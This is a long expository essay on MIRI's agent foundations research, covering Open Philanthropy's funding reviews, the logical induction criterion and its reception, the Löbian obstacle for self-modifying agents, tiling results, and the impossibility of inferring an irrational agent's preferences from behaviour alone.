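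He had two reasons for the first figure. First, he knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone find or fix a problem in a real one. His examples of such descriptions were AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and Solomonoff induction, the ideal prediction method it relies on. Second, he thought a very promising programme would have won more strong advocates among AI researchers. The second figure was lower because he preferred training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. If that worked, a harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed, and MIRI's theory would add little. A commenter objected that this approach might look better only because fewer people had looked for its flaws.

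Dewey considered whether the lack of advocates might be due to MIRI being outside academia and writing in an unusual style. He thought this was part of the explanation, but the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and had praised one of them, which they would have been less likely to do if the style had put them off. AI researchers had also taken up other problems MIRI had raised, such as how to build a system that accepts correction. If they were merely prejudiced against MIRI, they would probably have ignored those problems too.

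He then gave the best counterexample to his own argument. He believed that MIRI had made a significant advance in philosophical decision theory, yet few professional philosophers had become advocates of it. He blamed this on social factors and poor communication, largely because a very small number of philosophers had seriously evaluated the work and thought well of it. He knew of no comparable group for highly reliable agent design. His argument therefore depended less on how many researchers supported the programme than on whether any well-qualified outsider had studied it closely and been impressed.

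Later that year, a machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy did not name the researcher, but said they were interested in AI safety and were generally regarded as outstanding in the machine learning community, a view shared by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. It had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was close to the rate it had rejected in 2016.

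The review was the main new evidence about the research, but not the only reason for the larger grant. Open Philanthropy had by then made several other grants in AI safety and worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. It was still sceptical of the research after considering its advisers' opinions as a whole, and had become more confident only that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can act on a small chance of a large benefit, but mathematicians do not accept a theorem just because one excellent referee likes the proof when the others have doubts.

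The critic who had compared MIRI to a mystical tradition had meanwhile bet Carl Shulman, a researcher who was more optimistic about MIRI, $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would be more favourable. The question was precise enough to settle, but it concerned a funder's opinion, so Shulman could win without anyone showing that the research made AI safer. The critic conceded after the 2017 grant and said that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed. The money went to a charity of the winner's choice, and Shulman chose MIRI.

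## Logical induction: a stated problem and its solution

People who defend agent foundations usually cite logical induction as its main success. MIRI released the result in September 2016, too late for most of Open Philanthropy's reviewers to read it. The result concerns logical uncertainty, the problem of how to assign sensible probabilities to statements whose truth already follows from what one knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a standard for such probabilities, proves that an algorithm can meet it and derives many other properties from the standard.

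### Why ordinary probability fails

Suppose the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, but you have not computed it. The claim that it is a 7 follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every other statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the laws of probability, if A implies B then B is at least as probable as A. You must therefore be as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same laws require you to give the claim a probability of zero. Almost anyone who had not computed the digit would give the claim a probability of 10 per cent, but the laws rule this out in both cases.

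*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016), a post on the mathematics blog The n-Category Café, states the problem in terms of models, the mathematical structures that satisfy a set of axioms. Probabilities for arithmetical statements obey the usual laws of probability only if they describe uncertainty about which model is the true one. But a provable statement holds in every model, so its probability is always 1.

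Mathematicians become more confident in a claim by learning what follows from it. David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, gave an example in the comments on Yuan's post. Suppose you have worked out a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50 per cent sure it is right. A friend then points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. If you thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the formula was wrong and would still pass this test, you should now be 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent, sure. An ideal reasoner in ordinary probability theory would learn nothing from this, because it would already have known all the formula's consequences.

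Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave the usual argument for the laws of probability, showing that someone whose odds break these laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. This standard is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who has computed a digit of π can always take money from someone who has not, however sensible that person's odds are. I. J. Good had recognised this difficulty by 1950, and the philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells later called for a weaker betting standard.

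### Two methods that did not combine

In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant described how he found such a standard. In 2014 he and Abram Demski were working with two kinds of method.

Demski had proposed building a complete theory at random. The process draws sentences one at a time, keeps each one unless it contradicts those already kept, and takes a sentence's probability to be the chance that it ends up in the theory. These probabilities are coherent in the limit, meaning that with unlimited time to find contradictions, they obey all the usual laws of probability. But the method does not adjust its probabilities based on earlier results. For example, its probability that a distant digit of π is 7 depends on how likely the process is to draw that claim before a rival one, not on how often 7 appeared among earlier digits.

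Garrabrant set the other problem in August 2014. He called it the Benford test, after Benford's law, which says that about 30 per cent of the numbers in many collections begin with a 1. On day n, an algorithm has to give a probability for the nth sentence on a list. If some of those sentences look random to every sufficiently fast program, the algorithm's probabilities for them must approach the frequency with which they are true. For six months, Garrabrant and his group could not pass the test. In March 2015 he found an algorithm that passed, though he thought it "really hacky and ugly". It predicted sentences from the record of similar ones, but it was not clear that its probability for any single sentence would converge, and even less clear that this probability would be consistent with those for related sentences.

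He then looked for one algorithm that did both, even though the simplest ways to do each were incompatible. In February 2016, he noticed that the two requirements were special cases of a single one, that no gambler of a suitable kind can win without limit by betting against the probabilities. The gambler starts with a finite amount of money, sees the probabilities each day and bets whenever they like. If the probabilities fail the Benford test, one kind of gambler can win without limit, and if they are not coherent in the limit, another kind can. He and Jessica Taylor proved the same day that probabilities meeting the single requirement exist.

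### The logical induction criterion

The final definition has four parts.

1. **Prices.** On each day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence φ in a formal language. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75 per cent.
2. **A deductive process.** This is a growing list of proved sentences, and Dₙ is the list on day n. It could contain, for example, every theorem of arithmetic whose proof has at most n characters.
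3. **Traders.** A trader is a program that produces a strategy each day for buying and selling shares, based on the prices so far. It must write out the strategy in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of n. The strategy must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices produces only a tiny change in the trade.
4. **Exploitation.** A "world" marks every sentence true or false. On day n, one values everything the trader has bought and sold in each world that Dₙ has not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and worlds, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

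Suppose Tᵢ is the trade on day i and W(T) is the value of T in world W. The trader exploits the market if the values W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), taken over all n and all worlds W consistent with Dₙ, are bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a proof appears on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day is never down by more than $4.50, the cost of nine shares. From day 10 every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, and the market is not a logical inductor.

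A trader can also exploit the market without owning a share that ever pays out. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither sentence separately, and that φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30. Ten shares of each cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, the twenty shares together are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. A trader who could keep repeating this purchase would exploit the market, so its prices have to reflect the logical relation between the two sentences.

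### How the algorithm sets its prices

The prices depend on what the traders would do, and the traders respond to the prices. A sentence can also refer to its own price. Let χ be a sentence that is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy χ if its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which it did neither.

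Taylor was the first to point out that continuity solves this problem. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between. For many sentences at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It adjusts any list of prices by raising the price of each sentence the trader would buy and lowering the price of each it would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost $0, so it cannot make a profit.

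This handles one trader, but the criterion covers infinitely many. The algorithm combines them into a single "trading firm", taking in more of them each day. For every whole number b, it makes a copy of each trader with a budget of b dollars and scales back any trade that could lose more than that. It uses every b because there is no way to know in advance how much a successful trader will need to risk. The copy of trader number k with budget b then gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ in the firm. Together, these weighted copies can lose at most $2.

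If some trader could exploit the market, its copy with a large enough budget would make all the same trades. The firm would receive a fixed share of that copy's unlimited winnings, and the other copies could lose no more than $2 in total, so the firm would exploit the market too. The algorithm therefore only has to set prices at which the firm makes almost nothing. It approximates the fixed point with an error below 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so the firm never gains more than $1 in total and no trader in it can exploit the market.

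### What the criterion implies

Most of the proofs show that if the prices lacked some desirable property, a trader could make money from the fault. For example, if the price of a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, so every price must eventually settle. Garrabrant and colleagues use similar arguments to show that the final prices obey the laws of probability.

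Demski's method already did that much, but logical induction also gives accurate probabilities before the proofs arrive. For example, a program may always output 0, 1 or 2 even though no general proof of this exists, and it may take longer to run as the input n grows. Each case can still be proved by running the program. The inductor's price on day n for the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n approaches $1 as n grows, even if that run would take millions of days to finish. If the price kept dropping below 99 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make at least a cent. Similarly, the inductor's probabilities for the three possible outputs approach a sum of 1 before anyone knows which output is right.

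The digits of π show how a logical inductor learns from frequencies. The Ackermann function A grows so fast that nobody could write out even A(4, 4). Let φₙ be the claim that the A(n, n)th digit of π is a 7. Checking φₙ soon becomes hopeless as n grows. If the price of φₙ on day n kept returning to 15 cents, a trader could sell a share each time. It would collect 15 cents and, if one such digit in ten is a 7, pay out 10 cents on average. If the price kept returning to 6 cents, the trader could gain 4 cents on average by buying. The trader can keep its risk bounded by staking only part of its money and waiting for earlier bets to be settled before making new ones. The price on day n must therefore approach 10 cents. The price for each digit later moves to 0 or $1 as proofs arrive.

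This argument assumes that no efficient strategy can pick out places where 7 is unusually common or rare. Nobody has proved this, and as Yuan points out, mathematicians do not even know that each digit appears a tenth of the time in π. If a fast program could find a pattern, some trader would use it and the prices would have to reflect it.

When no proof or disproof of a sentence exists, its price stays strictly between $0 and $1, even in the limit. If the price fell towards zero, a trader with $1 could spend 50 cents when it dropped below 50 cents, 25 cents when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on, getting at least one share each time. The trader would never spend more than its dollar, but there would always be a world in which every share paid out, so its possible winnings would have no limit.

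A logical inductor's beliefs about its own current probabilities also become accurate, and its price for a sentence like χ approaches 50 cents. It trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones, whereas Löb's theorem prevents a reasoner that relies only on proof from trusting itself in the corresponding way.

### What the guarantees leave out

Nearly all of these results concern the limit and give no useful bound on how long the inductor takes to get close to it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, such as setting every price to zero on day 23, leaves it a logical inductor. So no finite record of a system's beliefs could show that it fails the criterion, since its later beliefs might still make it meet the criterion. The criterion therefore cannot serve as a test for a real AI system.

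The algorithm is also much slower than the traders it is protected against. Each trader runs in polynomial time, but the trading firm that combines them does not. Real reasoners more often face opponents with at least as much computing power as they have. Garrabrant and colleagues note that stricter time limits on the traders would give a faster but "dumber" inductor. In MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Soares called the algorithm computable "though inefficient", and *Logical Induction* describes it as ultimately impractical.

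A logical inductor also cannot direct its computation toward a chosen question. Someone who needs to know whether a bridge design is safe wants to spend their effort on that question, but the inductor keeps refining its prices for everything.

### Which came first, the question or the answer?

Before Garrabrant found the logical induction criterion, MIRI had listed good reasoning under logical uncertainty, in the limit of unlimited time, as one of its big open problems. This named a topic without stating a precise problem to solve. Garrabrant and colleagues agree that a major obstacle was that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution", and that researchers had worked from lists of desiderata instead.

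The Benford test and coherence in the limit were more precise, so people who disagreed about what good reasoning is could still agree on whether an algorithm had both properties. In 2015 Garrabrant set out to find an algorithm that had both, and he found one the next year. This is a small-scale case of agent foundations researchers stating a target problem and then solving it. But only Garrabrant, Demski and a few people around MIRI had taken up the problem, and they had not shown that an algorithm with both properties would be a good reasoner in general.

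The betting criterion dates from the same day as the first proof that something satisfied it, so nobody could have agreed on it beforehand, and the case for it has to come from what it implies. The paper lists 17 desiderata, and its algorithm meets the first 12. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only two of these, that it be computable and that traders be unable to exploit it, and proved that the other ten follow. Garrabrant reports that the first algorithm to pass both of his earlier tests already had basically all the properties in the final paper. This suggests that the criterion describes something real, because a definition made to fit two tests would be unlikely to satisfy so many other requirements by accident.

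The same team compiled the list after finding its answer, which weakens this evidence. But the team did not invent the entries, many of which came from people with no stake in MIRI's algorithm, such as Good in 1950 and the logician Haim Gaifman in 1964. The list also includes requirements that the algorithm fails, since it is not efficient and does not direct its computation towards decisions. It is unclear whether the algorithm handles questions about impossible situations, or evidence that was known before a theory was invented.

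The algorithm also fails a requirement of Gaifman's. As a reasoner checks more and more cases of a general claim, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", its confidence should approach certainty if the claim is true. No computable method can meet this requirement and also be coherent in the limit. In 2013 Will Sawin and Demski proved the stronger result that even a very weak form of coherence conflicts with the requirement if the computable method also avoids unwarranted certainty. Their theorem showed that an attractive earlier proposal by Marcus Hutter and others could not be computed, even approximately. It also showed that no solution could meet the whole list of requirements, so somebody had to choose which one to give up, a choice the theorem does not determine.

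Computability, Altair's example of a successful definition, had stronger support than logical induction because several independent definitions of it turned out to be equivalent. Logical induction has only one definition, though that definition has many consequences. *Logical Induction* (Critch, 2016), a set of lecture slides that MIRI published, lists the search for minimal conditions among the open questions, so even the criterion's inventors did not yet know how much of it was needed.

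### How mathematicians and computer scientists responded

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, announced the paper on his blog, Shtetl-Optimized. In *Stuff That's Happened* (2016), he called it sophisticated and hoped that mathematicians, logicians, computer scientists and economists would give it the attention it deserved. He had argued in 2013 that any account of logical uncertainty would need complexity theory, and Garrabrant and colleagues cite that argument as an inspiration.

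Matt Leifer, a physicist who works on the foundations of quantum theory, replied that the paper addressed a "pseudo problem". In his view, a rational person has to refuse only bets that they *believe* are certain to lose. A mathematician who does not know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can therefore bet on it without being irrational. Leifer accepted that this gives up some standard mathematics. For example, the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims have to add up in the usual way only for someone who believes the claims are mutually exclusive. He thought the paper had identified conditions under which people would reason inductively about mathematics, but had not shown that every rational person must.

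Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the paper, answered that Hacking had proposed something similar in 1967 and that Eells had explained why it was too weak. Hacking's proposal penalises people only for contradicting what they already know and gives them no reason to find out more. Under the new criterion, someone who ignores an easily detected pattern keeps losing money. This is a good reply if the goal is a theory of how to reason well. Leifer wanted only a theory of what rationality forbids, so the two disagreed about which question to ask, and neither disputed a theorem.

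At the n-Category Café, Corfield objected that mathematicians get their best hunches from analogies, as when Leonhard Euler found the sum of the reciprocals of the squares by treating (sin x)/x like a polynomial. Benson-Tilsen replied that an inductor would learn from any analogy that a fast program could write as two lists of matching statements. If the statements in each pair were usually both true or both false, the inductor's probabilities for them would come to reflect this. Mike Shulman, a mathematician, found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies could be written that way. Terence Tao gave no opinion of MIRI's approach to the problem. He mentioned a different one by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, which he said did not yet have much of a rigorous framework.

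These readers took the work seriously, but none said they had checked the proofs, which take up much of the paper's 130 pages. Yuan was also a former MIRI intern who had since tutored its staff. Aaronson had never worked with MIRI, as far as Soares knew.

MIRI said in 2016 that it was submitting the paper to journals. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), was presented at TARK, a refereed conference on rationality and knowledge. Conference referees rarely check every line of a long appendix, so this review was less thorough than the Clay rules demand. The theorems are at least in a form that specialists could check or translate into Lean. Lean could confirm that the theorems follow from the definitions, but that would not resolve Leifer's objection.

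### Later work and use

Researchers around MIRI soon began to study logical inductors as mathematical objects. MIRI's October 2016 newsletter listed four new posts, including one showing that the set of logical inductors is not convex, so averaging the prices of two logical inductors does not always produce a logical inductor. Much of the later discussion took place on the forum LessWrong, whose *Logical Induction* page lists a long introduction by Mark Xu from 2021 and one for software engineers by Alex Flint from 2022.

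The most direct academic successor is *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer. It addresses how to act, a question logical induction had left open. An agent faces an endless series of decisions, some of which may depend on distant digits of π or on other agents that can predict its actions. Simple programs, which the paper calls hypotheses, recommend options and predict the rewards. A rational agent must keep testing hypotheses that predict more than it expects to get, and must follow those whose recommendations earn the predicted rewards. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove that such an agent learns to value a bet on an unpredictable digit at its average payout. They also work out which patterns of behaviour such agents can settle into when they play a game repeatedly.

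None of this put logical induction into a working AI system. In 2016 Critch proposed using inductors to ask new questions about AI alignment. Soares called them a promising step towards a version of AIXI that is part of the world it reasons about, which he had hoped to have by 2020. Both wanted a model to reason with and did not expect engineers to run the algorithm. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's theory is similarly limited, since its guarantees also describe what happens in the long run.

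## The Löbian obstacle and other impossibility results

An agent that relies only on proof cannot trust its own future beliefs, although a logical inductor can. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this limit in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). It is the best-known negative result in agent foundations, so it is the natural place to look for a barrier like the one Baker, Gill and Solovay found for P versus NP.

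Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied AI systems that build their own successors. According to the paper's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they refined the work at two MIRI workshops, in November 2012 with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano, and in April 2013. A tiling agent approves building agents very like itself, with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles across a floor. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant treat this as related to the alignment problem, because an agent needs to know whether it can trust its future selves to help with its goals, just as people need to know this about an AI system.

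### Löb's theorem

For a formal theory T that includes ordinary arithmetic, □φ is the statement "T proves φ". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. A consistent T therefore cannot prove □φ → φ for every φ, which means it cannot prove, for each statement, that the statement is true if T proves it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is a contradiction, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves the contradiction.

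The proof uses three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- If T proves A, then T also proves □A.
- T proves that if □(A → B) and □A hold, then □B holds.
- T proves □A → □□A.

It also needs a self-referential sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Roughly, ψ means "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. The argument then takes five steps.

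1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ). By the first two conditions, T also proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
2. By the third condition, □ψ implies □□ψ, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
3. T proves □φ → φ by assumption, so it proves □ψ → φ.
4. That statement is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
5. By the first condition T then proves □ψ, and step 3 gives φ.

### Why a proof-based agent cannot approve its own copy

One of Open Philanthropy's advisers liked an example from the theorem-prover paper, in which an operating system may rewrite its own code but must never overwrite one particular file. Suppose the system acts only if it has a proof in T that the file will not be overwritten. This causes no difficulty for ordinary actions such as saving a photograph, where the system first checks a proof that the photograph will go somewhere else on the disk.

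Now the system considers installing a faster version of itself that follows the same rule. It cannot check every action of the new version in advance, because a better version should find actions the old one never thought of. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle therefore requires an agent to justify trust in its successor by general reasoning rather than by predicting what the successor will do.

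Let S(b) be the statement "if the new version takes action b, the file survives". The new version will take b only after finding a proof of S(b) in T. To conclude from this that the file is safe, the old version needs T to prove □S(b) → S(b) for every b. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions where it can already prove S(b). The old version would therefore have to verify every possible action in advance, which the general argument was meant to avoid. It cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

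There may be nothing wrong with the new version. If T is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, both versions will keep the file safe, and a person who believes T is sound can see this. The old version cannot use that belief because T does not prove it. Adding the belief as an axiom means the old version now reasons in a stronger theory, which proves that T is sound but does not prove its own soundness.

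### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest way around the obstacle is to have each successor reason in a weaker theory than its predecessor. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉. After a hundred replacements, the agent uses T itself, and the sequence contains no weaker theory for its successor to use.

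One of Open Philanthropy's advisers thought that a chain of this kind would be good enough in practice. Soares agreed that it helped "in a sense", but he thought the failure showed that existing theories of reasoning were missing something, and that a long finite chain would avoid the failure without explaining it. A long enough chain might be sufficient for running a real agent, but MIRI was not trying to do that.

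In their paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also give two constructions of an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start. The mathematician Nik Weaver describes both in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013).

Parametric polymorphism achieves this by replacing the fixed number with a variable. Each agent's theory includes a symbol κ for the number of steps still to come, and the agent must prove that its action is safe for κ steps, whatever κ is. There is nothing to prove if κ is zero, and otherwise the agent only has to trust its successor for κ − 1 steps. Its theory therefore includes the assumption that if a successor proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. This is slightly weaker than assuming that φ(κ) is true, so Löb's theorem does not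 apply. The value of κ falls with every replacement, but every agent uses the same theory.

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a version called model polymorphism in HOL4, a theorem prover based on higher-order logic (HOL). They built a copy of HOL inside HOL and wanted to show that whatever the inner copy proves is true outside it. This required a model of the inner copy, a collection of sets in which its axioms hold. HOL cannot prove that such a model exists, since that would prove HOL consistent. So they assumed there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the sets below it form a model of set theory.

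One such cardinal justifies only one layer of trust. With n + 1 of them, the outer logic can trust inner proofs that assume n, and model polymorphism treats n as a variable. Open Philanthropy's external reviewer knew of no earlier general-purpose system that could support such reasoning to any depth. Soares reported in 2016 that work on applying the approach to a program that actually replaces itself was slow because HOL needed further development.

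Weaver proposed restricting what the successor may do. If the successor can think but not act, the first agent only has to accept the successor's conclusion that a particular action is allowed, and Weaver's paper had already solved that problem. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean letting it rewrite some parts of its code but not others. An adviser similarly suggested having an agent improve individual components. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it did not help, though he did not explain why.

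An agent can also give up certainty. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz showed that an agent can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If its probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, it is certain of that. It never knows the exact value, and this blocks the paradoxes. A sentence that asserts that its own probability is below one half gets a probability of exactly one half, and the agent can narrow that probability down to any range, however small, without learning whether it is below one half. Stuart Armstrong, then at the University of Oxford, pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

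### Recent work on trust without proof

Armstrong removed an obstacle but did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling theorems for such agents. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times, a person and an AI system, or an AI system and the person who wants to switch it off.

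Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you money, but before the toss you would want to be someone who pays, since this is worth $45 on average. An ordinary agent would therefore have a reason to rewrite itself before the toss, while an updateless agent would pay without needing to.

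In the simplest theorem, the agent chooses a policy for every situation in a single calculation. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. If reward depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying", because the agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later one.

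Their main theorem covers agents that make each choice separately. For example, a robot may be able to hard-wire on Monday a choice it would otherwise make on Tuesday. It knows that on Tuesday it would take the action with the highest expected value, but not which action that would be. Under five assumptions, the robot never expects to do better by hard-wiring the choice than by leaving it to Tuesday. This satisfies the Vingean principle, at least in form.

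The result depends heavily on its assumptions. One restricts each self-modification to a single later choice, and others require the world to be fair and the agent to know its own decision procedure. Another rules out certain failures of coordination. For example, suppose an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It wins $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, and it might do better by rewriting itself.

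The most demanding assumption is that Monday's robot correctly estimates, or overestimates, the value of Tuesday's choice without knowing what the choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and say that it nearly violates the Vingean principle. The proof also uses probabilities about the agent's own probabilities, and the known framework for these is computationally infeasible. Demski and colleagues would like to use logical induction instead, but a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which makes them a poor basis for commitments. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto did not produce a tiling theorem.

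A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the demanding assumption. If the agent's estimate of its later choice is wrong by at most ε, no self-modification looks better by more than ε. For the agent to tile in the long run, the error must still shrink to zero across all available modifications as the agent learns. On his mentor page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Demski describes a project on when one logical inductor should trust another. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents progress by AI.

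Work on the original, logical version also continues. The LessWrong post *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) begins with a program that accepts provably safe successors but fails to prove itself safe, then changes the setup so that the program regains trust in itself.

### Whether the obstacle applies to real AI systems

The Löbian obstacle is an impossibility result. An agent that acts only on proofs in a consistent theory cannot justify relying on a successor's proofs in the same theory by a general argument inside that theory. Everyone in the dispute over the obstacle can accept this theorem, since they disagree about whether real AI systems will be agents of this kind.

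Some proposed designs come close. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes one, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code once it finds a proof that justifies the change. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* extends the difficulty to several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences. It offers two replacement logics and argues that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on a logic with this fault. But those models idealise how agents reason, so the argument does not show that any working system has the fault.

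Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), objected that AI had succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, and that an agent's proofs about the world still depend on assumptions about the probabilities of observations, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The two Open Philanthropy advisers who expected AI systems to rely on heuristics or training had similar doubts, though one of them wrote that anyone who thought the matter was clearly settled had probably not engaged with the case for the obstacle.

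That adviser referred to an essay by Christiano, *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, which is the fullest statement of the critics' case. Christiano imagines an AI system that shares our values and estimates quantities as well as we do. One such quantity is how good the world would be if the system built a certain successor. If the system does not predictably overestimate or underestimate it, it will make reasonable decisions about successors without a special theory of self-trust. People likewise trust themselves because of their track record, not because of an axiom. They also treat their own judgements as evidence, which further evidence can outweigh. For example, someone who learns "I think Y is 49 per cent likely, and Y is true" starts to believe Y.

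He also considered the argument that a long series of self-modifications needs near-certainty at every step. He thought the number of modifications would be in the tens, not the billions, because ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system more than thirteen times as efficient. He added that older versions could watch newer ones, and that an AI system as capable as a person could take over the problem of making the changes reliable. But this reply assumes that the first system already shares our values and has well-calibrated beliefs, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

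Soares replied that if heuristics "are approximating something that wouldn't work", they probably will not work well either. The self-reference behind Löb's theorem also arises outside logic, and he thought anyone designing heuristics for self-referential reasoning should know which kinds of self-reference are reliable. MIRI used logic because mathematics had no better tool for claims about what programs do, and it did not intend to build AI systems out of theorem provers.

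His reply is convincing only if the heuristics approximate proof search. A trained system that predicts how well its successor will perform is closer to Christiano's estimator, and Soares agreed with the adviser that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the problem. They still disagreed about whether people need to understand such reasoning to make an AI system safe. The obstacle matters most for systems that rely on formal verification. A program that installed only updates with machine-checked safety proofs would need some answer to it, although a long finite chain might be enough.

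Like a barrier, the obstacle lets a reader reject some claims before finding the mistake in them. One such claim is that an agent can prove its successor safe by trusting the successor's proofs in their shared theory. The obstacle led MIRI's researchers to parametric polymorphism, the theorem-prover work and probabilistic self-reference. They also used Löb's theorem to prove a positive result about cooperation. Suppose each of two programs cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that the other will. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists and they do.

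Baker, Gill and Solovay's result affected methods that complexity theorists already relied on, whereas few AI researchers were trying to build agents that act only on proofs. The Löbian obstacle therefore mainly redirected the work of the people who had found it. Later researchers cite it and often work around it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It says the obstacle forbids fully certifying a successor, which is too broad, since an agent can fully certify one that uses a weaker theory. A commenter on Demski's post *Seeking collaborators* preferred to assume that the system never rewrites a fixed "meta level" of its learning algorithm, and to see how much one could prove about the rest.

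### Inferring what an irrational agent wants

Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a different kind of result in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer people's preferences from their behavior, which is hard because people make mistakes. A chess player who loses may have wanted to win but planned badly, or wanted to lose and planned well.

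Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person's behaviour as a policy π, which specifies an action for every possible history. They explain this policy using a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π. For any reward function, there is a planner that makes the pair fit, so we cannot infer anything about what the person wants from behaviour alone, even if we observe all of it.

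The obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. They show that this does not help, because three absurd explanations are always nearly as simple as the simplest one:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward.
- The person is perfectly rational, and wants only to do exactly what π prescribes at each moment.
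- The person is perfectly anti-rational, and wants to avoid doing what π prescribes.

Applying p to R generates π for any pair that fits. A description of π therefore need not be much longer than that of the simplest pair, and only a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three absurd pairs. The true explanation can be altered in a similar way, by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back before planning. The behaviour is the same and the program is hardly longer, but an AI system that adopted this altered explanation would work against everything the person wants.

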